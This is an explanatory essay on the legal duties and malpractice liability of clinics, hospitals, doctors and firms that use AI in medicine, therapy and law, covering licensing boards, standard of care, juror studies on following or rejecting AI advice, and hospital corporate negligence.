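# Professional duties and malpractice liability for firms that deploy AI in medicine, therapy and law

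## What duties come with a professional licence, and who enforces them?

A professional licence is a state's permission to do work that is illegal without it. American doctors, psychotherapists and lawyers all need one. Licence holders must be competent, put the patient or client first, keep proper records, and work at a level that other members of their profession would accept. Anyone who falls short can lose the licence and may also have to compensate the person harmed.

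Hospitals, clinics, law firms and app companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work, and sometimes all of it. The developer is the company that builds the system, and the deployer is the company that uses it with patients, clients or the public. One company can be both. The software has no professional licence, and the firm using it usually does not have one either.

Four kinds of legal action can follow when professional work goes wrong. A licensing board can discipline the professional. The injured person can sue the professional for malpractice, meaning negligence in professional work, or can sue the maker or seller of a defective product. The state can act against people or companies that practise without a licence or deceive the public. These actions apply to different parties and require different proof, so one defendant may be liable for the same bad advice when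 another is not.

### Licences and the boards behind them

In the United States, individual states license professionals. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* describes practising medicine as a privilege granted by the state, not an inherent right. Every state has a medical practice act that sets the entry requirements and gives a board the power to enforce them. The aim is to keep incompetent or dishonest people away from patients, who can seldom judge a doctor's skill in advance. The boards are made up of volunteer doctors and members of the public, usually appointed by the governor, and doctors' licence fees fund their work. The state's highest court usually makes the rules for lawyers.

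A licence's scope of practice is the set of acts that the law reserves to its holders. For doctors the scope is very wide. The Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine* includes choosing diagnostic tests for a condition, deciding to refer a patient to a specialist, and taking responsibility for the patient's overall care, including the treatment options. An unlicensed person who makes those decisions commits an offence. Californian clinics can delegate some tasks to unlicensed medical assistants, but not the decisions behind them. The tasks must be routine, technical and non-invasive, and a licensed supervisor must be on the premises.

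A disciplinary case often starts with a complaint from a patient, a colleague, a hospital or another state's board. The board investigates and can hold a hearing. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* lists outcomes ranging from a reprimand, a fine or compulsory training, through probation and limits on practice (such as loss of prescribing rights), to suspension and revocation. If patients face immediate danger, the board can suspend the doctor's licence before it finishes investigating. Otherwise the doctor has a right to notice and a fair hearing, because courts treat the licence as a form of property, as the American Association for Physician Leadership points out.

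Grounds for discipline include neglecting a patient, keeping inadequate records and giving care below the accepted standard, and a board can act on any of them before a patient is harmed. When one state disciplines a doctor, the Federation of State Medical Boards alerts within 24 hours the other states where that doctor holds a licence. This system depends on there being a named person whose career is at risk.

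The U.S. Constitution limits how far a licensing board can police professionals whose work consists of talk. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sided eight to one with a Colorado counsellor who challenged a state ban on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech according to viewpoint and had to pass the strictest constitutional test. The majority reasoned that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications, not their opinions. Colorado had conceded that a life coach, who needs no licence, could lawfully give the same advice. Justice Kagan, concurring, thought that a law regulating the content of therapy without taking a side would pose a harder question. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation*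 (2026) reported new doubts about how far boards can regulate harmful practices that involve speech. The ruling leaves licence requirements in place but makes it harder for boards to supervise spoken advice.

### What a malpractice plaintiff has to prove

Discipline pays the patient nothing. For compensation the patient has to sue, and the LSU Law Center's *Medical Malpractice Claims* sets out the four elements of the claim:

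- duty: a legal relationship between doctor and patient that obliges the doctor to take care;
- breach: conduct that falls short of that obligation;
- causation: a link between the breach and the injury;
- damage: an injury on which a court can put a monetary value.

Duty comes from the professional relationship, which can arise from as little as a phone call. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* (Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases that began with one. In *Adams v. Via Christi Regional Medical Center*, a doctor took a call from a mother whose daughter, a former patient, had abdominal pain early in pregnancy. He gave an opinion without examining the daughter or speaking to her, and she died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Taking the call and offering advice had made her his patient, and he was liable for her death. In *Estate of Kundert v. Illinois Valley Community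 Hospital*, a mother phoned about her baby's high fever and was told that medicine and tepid baths would be enough. The baby died of bacterial meningitis. The court dismissed the claim, partly because the person on the phone had also explained that the hospital lacked the staff and equipment to treat infants, which amounted to declining the patient. The two cases are not easy to reconcile, since both callers received medical advice and presumably relied on it.

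Courts measure breach against the standard of care, which is the level of skill and care the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession in the same situation. Customary practice is strong evidence of that standard but not always decisive. In the classic case, *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm while under tow, and the court held the tug owner liable because the tugs lacked equipment to receive storm warnings, even though such equipment was far from universal. Washington's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Helling v. Carey*, where an ophthalmologist had not tested a patient under 40 for glaucoma because the disease is so rare at that age. The court held that the doctor should have done the test because it was inexpensive and harmless. Attaluri and colleagues report that many state legislatures responded by defining the standard of care in statute. How courts apply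 the standard to a doctor who used AI is less settled.

The patient must prove that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Some errors, such as a sponge left inside a patient after surgery, need no explanation. Nearly all others require an expert witness from the profession. In American courts, each side hires and pays its own expert, and a lay jury chooses between them. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert whose view is often decisive, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. An American patient may need an expert even to file a suit. More than half the states require an affidavit of merit, which White and Williams' *In a Rare Display of Unanimity* describes as a sworn statement, filed with the complaint, that an expert already supports the claim. In January 2026, the Supreme Court held that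 Delaware's version of the rule does not apply in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy*. Patients file most malpractice claims in state courts, where they still have to comply.

A claim that looks strong can fail because the patient cannot prove that the breach caused the injury. The LSU Law Center gives the example of a hospital patient who repeatedly received the wrong dose of a blood pressure medicine and lost a leg. The breach and the injury are clear, but the patient's lawyer must still prove, through an expert, that the right dose would have saved the leg. The harm must also be of a kind that a careful doctor could have foreseen.

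An employer is liable for the wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work. This rule, called vicarious liability, is why patients so often sue the hospital along with the nurse. It does not normally cover independent contractors, as many hospital doctors are, unless the hospital presented the doctor to patients as its own. An institution can also be liable for its own negligence, for example in choosing staff or equipment. Most claims settle. Insurers and other organisations must report a payment made on behalf of an individual practitioner to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals consult before they hire. They do not have to report a payment made on behalf of an institution alone, a gap that critics call the "corporate shield".

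### Defective products and unlicensed practice

Under product liability law, makers and sellers are liable for harm from defective products. In the strict form, which American courts developed in the 1960s, a seller is liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it took every possible precaution. The defect may be in the design, in the making of a particular item, or in the lack of a warning. If a developer trained a dosing system almost entirely on data from white patients, the system might have a design defect, and not disclosing that limit might be a failure to warn. These rules apply only if software counts as a "product", and courts have tended to hold that health care software does not, reasoning that it only makes recommendations and a doctor decides.

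Unlicensed practice means performing or offering, without a licence, acts that the law reserves to a licensed profession. In California, presenting oneself as practising medicine is enough to break the law, and the state need not show that anyone was hurt. Attorneys general can also bring cases under consumer protection law against businesses that deceive the public in any field, licensed or not. A business whose app falsely advertises its advice as coming from a doctor risks both kinds of action.

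### Why the licence belongs to a person

California's medical practice act defines a "person" as a natural person and says that corporations have no professional rights, privileges or powers. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 81-1004* (1982) concluded that an ordinary business corporation could not contract with licensed doctors to examine and treat other companies' workers, even if the doctors were independent contractors and did all of the medical work themselves. The opinion reasoned that licensing rests on personal qualification, personal responsibility and personal punishment, none of which fits a corporation, and that a commercial company standing between doctor and patient would divide the doctor's loyalties.

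This is the corporate practice of medicine doctrine. It has large exceptions, notably for nonprofit bodies and for licensed hospitals and clinics that do not interfere with doctors' medical judgment. Where the doctrine applies, it covers more than treatment. The Medical Board of California says a doctor must also decide how many patients a doctor sees in a given period and approve the choice of medical equipment, which would seem to include a diagnostic AI system.

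Investors have worked around the doctrine by using management companies to run the business side of practices that doctors formally own. Several states are now challenging this arrangement. DLA Piper (2026) reports that recent actions by California's attorney general call into question contract terms between these companies and medical practices. A new California statute bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the professional judgment of doctors and dentists, though Loma Linda University (2026) notes that it exempts hospitals and the entities they control. Oregon has had the doctrine since a 1947 court decision, and its 2025 law goes further. Holland & Knight (2026) warn that private parties can sue under that law without waiting for a regulator. In the American Medical Association's *Behind Oregon's first-in-nation law curbing corporate medicine*, the majority leader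 of Oregon's House says that partnerships with investors remain possible, but "we expect physicians to be in charge".

Law firms face a comparable rule. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4* forbids lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers, with narrow exceptions, and similar rules elsewhere keep outside owners out of most American firms. According to Shulga's *Private Equity Investment in Law Firms*, Arizona, Utah, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico allow some non-lawyer ownership or investment, while California, Illinois and Colorado have been moving to restrict it. Arizona opened law firm ownership to non-lawyers in 2021 and has since licensed the accounting firm KPMG, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nonlawyer-Owned Firms Fill Consumer Justice Gaps Left by Big Law* (2026), an article by the head of another firm with this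 kind of Arizona licence.

### One patient, three versions of the clinic

Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes. She reports some bruises through her clinic's app, and the clinic's AI system replies that she should stop taking the medicine. She stops, and three weeks later she has a stroke.

In the first scenario, a doctor at the clinic read and approved the reply before it went out. The board can discipline the doctor for care below the accepted standard. In a malpractice suit, the doctor's duty is clear, and the parties will argue over whether the doctor breached it and whether the patient would have had the stroke anyway. If the doctor is an employee, the clinic is vicariously liable. The patient can also try a product liability claim against the developer, who will reply that the software only made a suggestion and a doctor made the decision.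 A prosecutor would have little basis for an unlicensed practice charge, since a doctor made the decision that only a licensed person may make.

The outcome may differ if the clinic's website names a doctor as medical director, but the doctor never looked at the message or any other. The board may then have an easier case, at least for neglect. If the doctor does not own the practice, the Medical Board of California treats the arrangement itself as prohibited. In its view, the non-doctors who run the business are practising without a licence, and the doctor may be aiding them. Penalties can be modest. In *Steinsmith v. Medical Board* (2000), a California Court of Appeal case about who may own a medical clinic, the doctor's fine was $500. The malpractice suit gets harder, because the doctor in *Adams* at least took a telephone call, while this one did nothing that looks like accepting a patient.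 The patient's lawyer would argue that lending a name to the clinic was acceptance enough. Even if that argument succeeds, the doctor's insurer may refuse to pay, since professional policies cover a doctor as a provider of care and not as the director of a facility. The claim against the developer gains some force, because nobody intervened between the software and the patient.

In the last version the clinic has no doctor, and the AI system answers patients on its own. The medical board has no licence to suspend. The usual source of a malpractice duty is missing, because no professional formed a relationship with the patient. Vicarious liability doesn't apply either, because software is not an employee whose negligence a court can attribute to an employer. The patient could still sue the clinic for its own negligence. A product liability claim looks more promising than in either earlier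 version, since no one can say that a doctor made the decision, but she would have to persuade a court that the system is a product and that it was defective. The state could accuse the company of unlicensed practice, if advice from software counts as practising medicine, or of deception, if the app let her believe that a doctor was reading her messages.

The patient, the message and the stroke are the same in each case. If no professional made the decision, which professional duties does the firm that deployed the AI owe the patient, and who can enforce them?

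## How is a doctor who used AI judged when a patient is harmed?

In the first version of the blood-thinner case, a doctor at the clinic read the AI system's reply and approved it. A court would start by asking, as it would with any doctor, whether a competent colleague would have told this patient to stop the medicine. The effect of the AI's involvement is less clear. It might help a doctor who relied on a tool the clinic supplied, hurt a doctor who ignored a correct warning, or make no difference. Much depends on how the court decides what counts as competent care, and American states differ on that.

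### Custom and reasonable care

In an ordinary negligence case, defendants can lose even if they followed the common practice of their trade. But for most of the twentieth century, doctors who followed the customary practice of their profession met the standard of care, and a jury could not find the practice itself careless. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) gives the two usual justifications for this rule, that lay jurors cannot judge medical methods and that doctors, unlike most businesses, put the people they serve ahead of profit. Some courts still apply the rule. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a ruling that customary care need not be "scientifically tested or proven effective".

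Under the rival test, a doctor is judged by what a reasonable doctor would have done, even if most doctors do something else. Peters found that by 2000 twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a reasonable-doctor test, together about 40 per cent of the states. A more recent survey of the standard instructions that judges read to juries found similar wording in a majority of states. The count is rough because many state courts use conflicting language. Even in states that officially follow custom, experts often testify about what is "acceptable" because they cannot know how many colleagues would have done the same.

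Peters thinks custom has had more respect than it deserves. Fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict blood sugar control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of yearly tests. On these figures, a doctor who skipped those tests was following custom.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that courts often adopt. Earlier Restatements covered malpractice only briefly, according to *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery in the Restatement*. In 2024 the institute's members approved a full treatment of malpractice law. Under Section 5, doctors must provide care that their peers would consider competent in a similar situation. This changes the standard from what doctors usually do to what they consider competent. Common practice is still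 evidence of competence, and usually good evidence, but a patient can argue that the practice is out of date.

An early draft came close to presuming that custom was correct, but the drafters took the presumption out after patients' lawyers objected. Peters, who advised the drafters and supports the result, points out that jurors still cannot invent medical norms, because the patient needs an expert to say that other doctors would regard the care as incompetent.

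A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. The American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) reproduces a summary in which Aaron, Robertson and colleagues warn doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. The Restatement already has some influence, though. Both the majority and the dissent cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Colorado talk therapy case, according to The ALI Adviser.

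English law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital had given without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. At the time, doctors disagreed about those precautions, and the hospital won because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what its staff had done. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how the House of Lords qualified this rule in *Bolitho* (1997), a case about a child who died after doctors did not intubate him. The doctors won, but the House of Lords held that a court can reject a supporting medical opinion that has no logical basis.

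*Bolam* explicitly protects a minority practice if responsible doctors support it. Many American states do the same through the "respectable minority" or "two schools of thought" doctrine. *Bolam* differs from the Restatement mainly in who checks the profession's opinion. Under *Bolitho* the judge asks whether that opinion makes sense, while an American jury chooses between experts who disagree about what their colleagues would accept. Either approach could protect both a doctor who follows a piece of AI advice and one who rejects it.

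### One chemotherapy dose, eight outcomes

In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen published an analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* that later writers usually start from. Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) later put a version of the case to members of the public. In that version, the standard dose of her chemotherapy drug is 900 mg every three weeks, and the hospital's AI system reads her file and recommends either that dose or 4,500 mg. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and either dose may turn out to have been the right one for her.

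| AI recommends | Right dose for this patient | Doctor gives | Result | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 900 mg | Good | No |
| 900 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg | Harm | **Yes** |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg | Harm | No |
| 900 mg | 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | Good | No |
| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | Good | No |
| 4,500 mg | 4,500 mg | 900 mg | Harm | No |
| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 4,500 mg | Harm | **Yes** |
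| 4,500 mg | 900 mg | 900 mg | Good | No |

Four of the eight rows end in harm, and the doctor is liable in two of them, both times for giving the non-standard dose. The last column can be worked out without the first, so on this analysis the AI's advice has no legal effect of its own. Following it does not excuse a doctor whose patient is harmed, and a doctor is not liable merely for ignoring advice that was right.

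Price, Gerke and Cohen, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, conclude that the safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". Following the system adds no legal risk when it agrees with standard practice, but when it disagrees, the doctor takes a legal risk by following it and none by ignoring it. Suppose it recommends a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms 20 patients and may be liable to all of them, while one who always ignores it harms 80 and is liable to none. The law would then discourage doctors from using AI in exactly the cases where it could improve on standard treatment.

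That conclusion holds only if the law protects standard treatment almost perfectly. Suppose instead that harmed patients win 40 per cent of the time after the non-standard dose and 5 per cent of the time after the standard one. Following the AI then leads to eight payouts and ignoring it leads to four. If the 5 per cent becomes 10, both lead to eight payouts. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on both how likely harm is and how likely liability is once harm has happened. The eight-row table covers only the second. Where courts adopt the Restatement, patients also have a better chance of showing that the standard dose had become obsolete, which would raise the 5 per cent figure.

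The table also assumes that everyone knows what standard treatment is. That may be fair for a chemotherapy dose, but it often isn't for other decisions. Peters cites research in which nearly half of doctors did not follow clinical guidelines, and notes that one prescription in five is for a use the regulator has not approved. When practice varies this much, a doctor can usually find an expert to defend either choice, and the AI's recommendation is further evidence for the choice it matches.

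Using AI only for confirmation is also a problem because the doctor cannot know beforehand whether it will confirm the decision. A doctor who gets a contrary answer and does not follow it has to explain why, with that answer on file.

Liability in two of the harmful rows could change as AI use becomes common. Once enough respected doctors follow AI recommendations that depart from usual practice, the respectable minority doctrine would begin to protect a doctor who did the same and whose patient was harmed. Liability for ignoring a correct recommendation should take longer to develop, because the doctrine also protects doctors who keep to the older practice. The law will therefore probably permit doctors to rely on AI well before it requires them to. Gerke has kept to the 2019 advice, telling Medical Economics (2025) that using AI to confirm a doctor's own decision is still safest "for now",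 though she thinks jurors may come to see following the AI as reasonable.

England is perhaps further along, because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates medical technology and issues national guidance. Berz argues that a doctor who relies on a system NICE has recommended starts from a strong position. The doctor can lose that position by using the system outside its intended purpose, using it on a patient group for which it has not been validated, or ignoring test results that contradict it. If an AI tool finds no sign of a brain tumour, but the areas it highlights on the scan make no sense for the suspected condition, a careful doctor orders conventional tests. Berz adds that patients may have a right to know beforehand if a system performs worse for people like them, since English law requires doctors to disclose risks a reasonable patient would think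 significant.

Missing records can also affect how a court judges the doctor. In *Keefe v. The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co.* (2010), the court gave a worker's evidence more weight because his employer had not taken the noise measurements required by law. Berz argues by analogy that if nobody kept the AI's output, or noted how the doctor weighed it, a court may draw its own conclusions from the missing record. *Shawe-Lincoln v. Neelakandan* (2012) shows a limit to this argument. The court refused to draw such a conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had been obliged to keep one.

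### When is it negligent not to use AI?

A patient might also complain that the doctor never consulted an AI system.

The usual starting point is *The Tj Hooper* (1932), the tugboat case from the previous section. Only one towing company equipped its tugs with radios. Other crews brought their own, and the sets on the two tugs in the case did not work. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have supplied working ones, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology. In Whitney's extract of the opinion, Hand stresses that a suitable radio was cheap and "reasonably reliable if kept up". The glaucoma test in *Helling v. Carey* was also cheap, and it was harmless.

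Medical AI only partly meets those conditions. Running one more scan through a system may cost little, but buying and integrating the system is expensive. Berz notes that the English health service lists 29 compliance steps for adopting one, 20 of them legally required. Medical AI can also do harm, unlike a puff of air at the eye, because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a biopsy.

Hand later expressed this kind of weighing as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (excerpted by Occidental College), a case about a leaking barge whose attendant had left the evening before. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P has to be the reduction in probability.

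In an example with invented figures, a radiology practice owned by its doctors is deciding whether to have AI check every brain scan for bleeding. Radiologists working alone miss a treatable bleed in one scan out of 2,000. The AI would catch half of these, preventing one injury in every 4,000 scans. If the average injury costs $400,000, then PL, the expected cost of the injuries prevented, is $100 a scan. The system costs $200,000 a year, plus $10 of a radiologist's time for each scan. A practice that reads 40,000 scans a year would pay $15 a scan, so by Hand's test it is careless not to use the AI. If the practice reads only 2,000 scans a year, it would pay $110 a scan, which is more than PL, so going without the AI is not careless under the test.

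If the AI wrongly flags 4 per cent of scans, and each false alarm leads to $1,500 of further tests, the burden rises by $60 a scan. The large practice's burden is then $75, still below the PL of $100. But if the AI catches only a quarter of the missed bleeds instead of half, PL falls to $50, which is less than the burden, and the duty no longer applies. Few practices could say with confidence which figure is right for their own radiologists and patients.

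That uncertainty is one of Berz's main objections to using the formula here. Another is that the formula combines harms and benefits across all patients. A system that helps most patients can easily pass the test even if it does worse for a minority with a rare condition, or for an ethnic group that was scarce in its training data. English courts weigh risks and burdens in a similar way but do not treat the formula as law. Most American malpractice courts don't either, and instead apply the profession's standards.

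Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that existing malpractice law will make machine diagnosis the standard of care once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis. They worried that if doctors risked a lawsuit only when they overruled the machine, hospitals would have less and less reason to pay for a doctor's opinion. Doctors would then lose the skill to notice when the machine's performance slipped, for instance because the patients had changed since its training. Froomkin and colleagues therefore proposed changing the liability rules to keep doctors meaningfully involved in diagnosis.

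The condition in their argument was hypothetical in 2019, but it is less so now that systems such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO outscore doctors on hard test cases. Even so, the prediction conflicts with the respectable minority doctrine, which allows doctors to diagnose without AI as long as a fair number of reputable doctors do. Under the Restatement's wording, a doctor also has to testify that other doctors regard working without AI as incompetent; an engineer's evidence that the machine is more accurate is not enough. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally did not see AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected that it would be. The sample is small, but this is the kind of opinion that would decide the question.

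Berz replies that a machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient, and negligence law judges individual decisions. She also points to stress tests in which hospital prediction models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries, despite good scores on conventional measures. In her view, a duty to use AI arises only when three conditions hold: a regulator has approved the system, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its scope, training data and limits to judge when to use it. The burden then shifts to the doctor to explain not using the system, and "mere unease" is not a good enough reason. The patient's refusal would be a good reason, as would evidence that the system does badly on similar patients.

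Berz accepts that using AI can become obligatory but wants an institution to decide when, which is sensible because no individual doctor can validate a diagnostic system. She would also require doctors to follow a particular recommendation only if they can understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it. This condition is harder to defend, because doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they understand poorly when trials show that the drugs work, and Berz herself says that explanations from AI systems can overwhelm the people who read them. If trials showed that patients did better when doctors followed an unexplained recommendation, a court might reasonably give the trials more weight than the missing explanation. Her article also leaves out generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, so it does not settle what a doctor owes a patient after asking a chatbot for a second opinion.

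### How potential jurors judge the doctor

No court appears to have directly decided whether a doctor is negligent for following wrong AI advice, rejecting correct advice, or not seeking any. In September 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* still cited the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason to study invented ones. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public read a short description of an invented case and judge whether the doctor's conduct was acceptable.

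Tobia and colleagues tested the chemotherapy example in March 2020 on a sample of American adults chosen to match the population by age, race and sex. Each person read one of four versions, in all of which the patient was harmed, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis included 1,356 of the 2,060 people who finished. Most of the others were excluded for failing comprehension checks. In 2023 a team that included all three researchers repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and published the results in the 2026 study.

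| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Under Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis, a doctor who rejects unusual AI advice and gives the standard dose should be safe from liability. Participants in 2020 rated that doctor slightly below one who accepted the unusual advice, and in 2023 the two ratings were statistically equivalent. In 2020, giving the dose the AI recommended, whichever dose it was, raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68.

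The 2026 study describes the second round as a successful replication, and the pattern is the same, but the effect of the AI's agreement fell from 1.22 points to 0.42, about a third of its former size. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the small changes in the instructions may have mattered. Another weakness of the experiment is that the advice was right in both versions where the doctor rejected it. Participants may dislike a doctor who ignores a correct warning, and might have reacted the same way if the warning had come from a colleague.

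The same study presented the story to 248 doctors at four German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on the expert opinion of doctors like these about what a competent doctor would do, which matters for the standard of care. They were more lenient overall than the American public. They rated the reasonableness of accepting standard advice at 6.03 and of rejecting it at 5.31, and they thought accepting non-standard advice was just as reasonable as accepting standard advice. A sample of German laypeople gave more weight than the doctors did to whether the treatment was standard.

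Radiology has produced the larger effects. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682) and whom the patient's side was now suing. Each person learned one of five things about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

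| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People were not significantly more lenient towards the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake. They were harsher when the AI had been right, an effect Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". Telling them the AI's error rates softened their judgement, clearly in the bleed case and less clearly in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is close to magic and become more forgiving of the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes.

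That may be so, but it is odd that participants treated the false alarms as an excuse for the radiologist. If half of a system's alarms are false, each alarm still means a one-in-two chance of bleeding in the brain, which is an excellent reason to look again before anyone gives the patient a blood thinner. A good lawyer for the patient would explain that risk to a real jury, and the radiologist's advantage might disappear.

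In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether the order of work matters. They gave 282 people another story about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged but the radiologist missed. Half were told that the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already on view. The rest were told that the radiologist read it alone, then read it again after seeing the AI's result. In the first group, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent in the second. The lower figure is about what the team had found when the story contained no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

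The second reading improved the radiologist's account of how the error happened but did not help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed a view before seeing the AI's, so it is unclear which change persuaded people. It also did not test what happens when the AI misses the bleed too. Participants heard that radiologists must use the care "ordinarily used by radiologists", which is a standard based on custom. The results might differ under the Restatement's test.

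These percentages do not predict verdicts. In the stories without AI, more than half of participants sided with the patient, whereas Peters cites studies in which patients win fewer than 30 per cent of real malpractice trials. Doctors win about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers think they should lose. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, watch the doctor give evidence and argue with one another before they vote. The participants did none of this, and the researchers had already settled that the patient was harmed. The differences between versions of the story are more informative than the percentages themselves, but even those differences might shrink after a week of testimony.

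The experiments also don't address whether doctors have a duty to use AI. In the stories without AI, participants were not told that the radiologist had not used an available AI system. The defendant was always the doctor, although the hospital often chooses the system, decides whether radiologists read a scan before or after seeing the system's result, and is in the best position to find out how often the system is wrong.

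## When is the hospital or clinic itself liable?

For a long time, American patients could not win a negligence suit against a hospital, because courts gave hospitals immunity as charities. By the 1960s the typical hospital was a large organisation that charged for its services, and the highest courts of Illinois and Pennsylvania ended the immunity in 1965. A patient harmed by care that involved AI can now try to hold the hospital liable for an employee's negligence, for the negligence of a contractor who seemed to be an employee, or for the hospital's own negligence.

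### Employees, contractors and the hospital's own negligence

If a nurse employed by a hospital dismisses a correct AI warning that a careful nurse would have acted on, the hospital is vicariously liable, even if its management did nothing wrong.

If the negligent doctor is an independent contractor, the patient has to argue apparent agency, an exception that makes a hospital liable for doctors it presented as its own. The patient must have relied on that impression, but courts have become less inclined to ask whether she would have gone elsewhere had she known the doctor was a contractor. When a hospital sends a scan to an outside radiology company, the patient seldom knows that the radiologist is not on the staff, so the argument has a fair chance of succeeding.

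In both cases the patient must prove that an individual was negligent. A claim for the hospital's own failures, known as corporate negligence, does not require that proof.

The leading case began in November 1960, when 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game in Illinois. The doctor on emergency call at the local hospital put the leg in plaster. Darling's toes swelled, darkened and went cold, and on the fourth day witnesses noticed a stench in the room. Nobody at the hospital reviewed the doctor's work or called in a specialist. Two weeks after the injury, Darling moved to another hospital, where surgeons eventually amputated his leg below the knee. The doctor settled for $40,000. The jury returned a $150,000 verdict against the hospital, and the court subtracted the doctor's settlement from it.

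In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, the hospital argued that, under the corporate practice doctrine, it had no power to tell a doctor what to do. Justice Schaefer (1965) rejected this because patients expect a hospital to try to cure them, and modern hospitals do far more than provide rooms in which doctors work. Following the customs of neighbouring hospitals was not enough to avoid liability either. The jury could also consider accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what was feasible, though none was conclusive. If a hospital adopts a policy on AI and then ignores it, a plaintiff could presumably use that policy as evidence against it.

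Pennsylvania adopted the doctrine in a case about a patient who, like the one in the clinic example, was taking a blood thinner. Linda Thompson came to Nason Hospital in 1978 after a collision with a school bus. The doctor who took charge of her care was a general practitioner with no specific training in dosing blood thinners. She bled into her brain and lost the use of her left side. Justice Zappala (1991), in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, allowed her claim against the hospital to continue and listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to its patients:

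- to take reasonable care that facilities and equipment are safe and adequate;
- to select and retain only competent doctors;
- to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls;
- to adopt and enforce rules and policies that ensure good care.

A hospital cannot pass these duties to anyone else, but the patient must show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the defect or procedure that caused the harm.

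The duty of oversight remains contested. In December 2023 a nine-judge Pennsylvania panel upheld a trial judge's decision to keep one such claim from the jury. Judge Olson (2023) agreed with the result but thought earlier cases had "created some confusion", while Judge Kunselman (2023) dissented and would have let the jury decide. It is also unclear how far the doctrine reaches beyond hospitals. Zappala based the doctrine on the modern hospital's role in coordinating a patient's total care, and an app clinic that offers a single service can argue it never took on that role. The clinic would still owe ordinary reasonable care.

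### What a careful hospital does with an AI system

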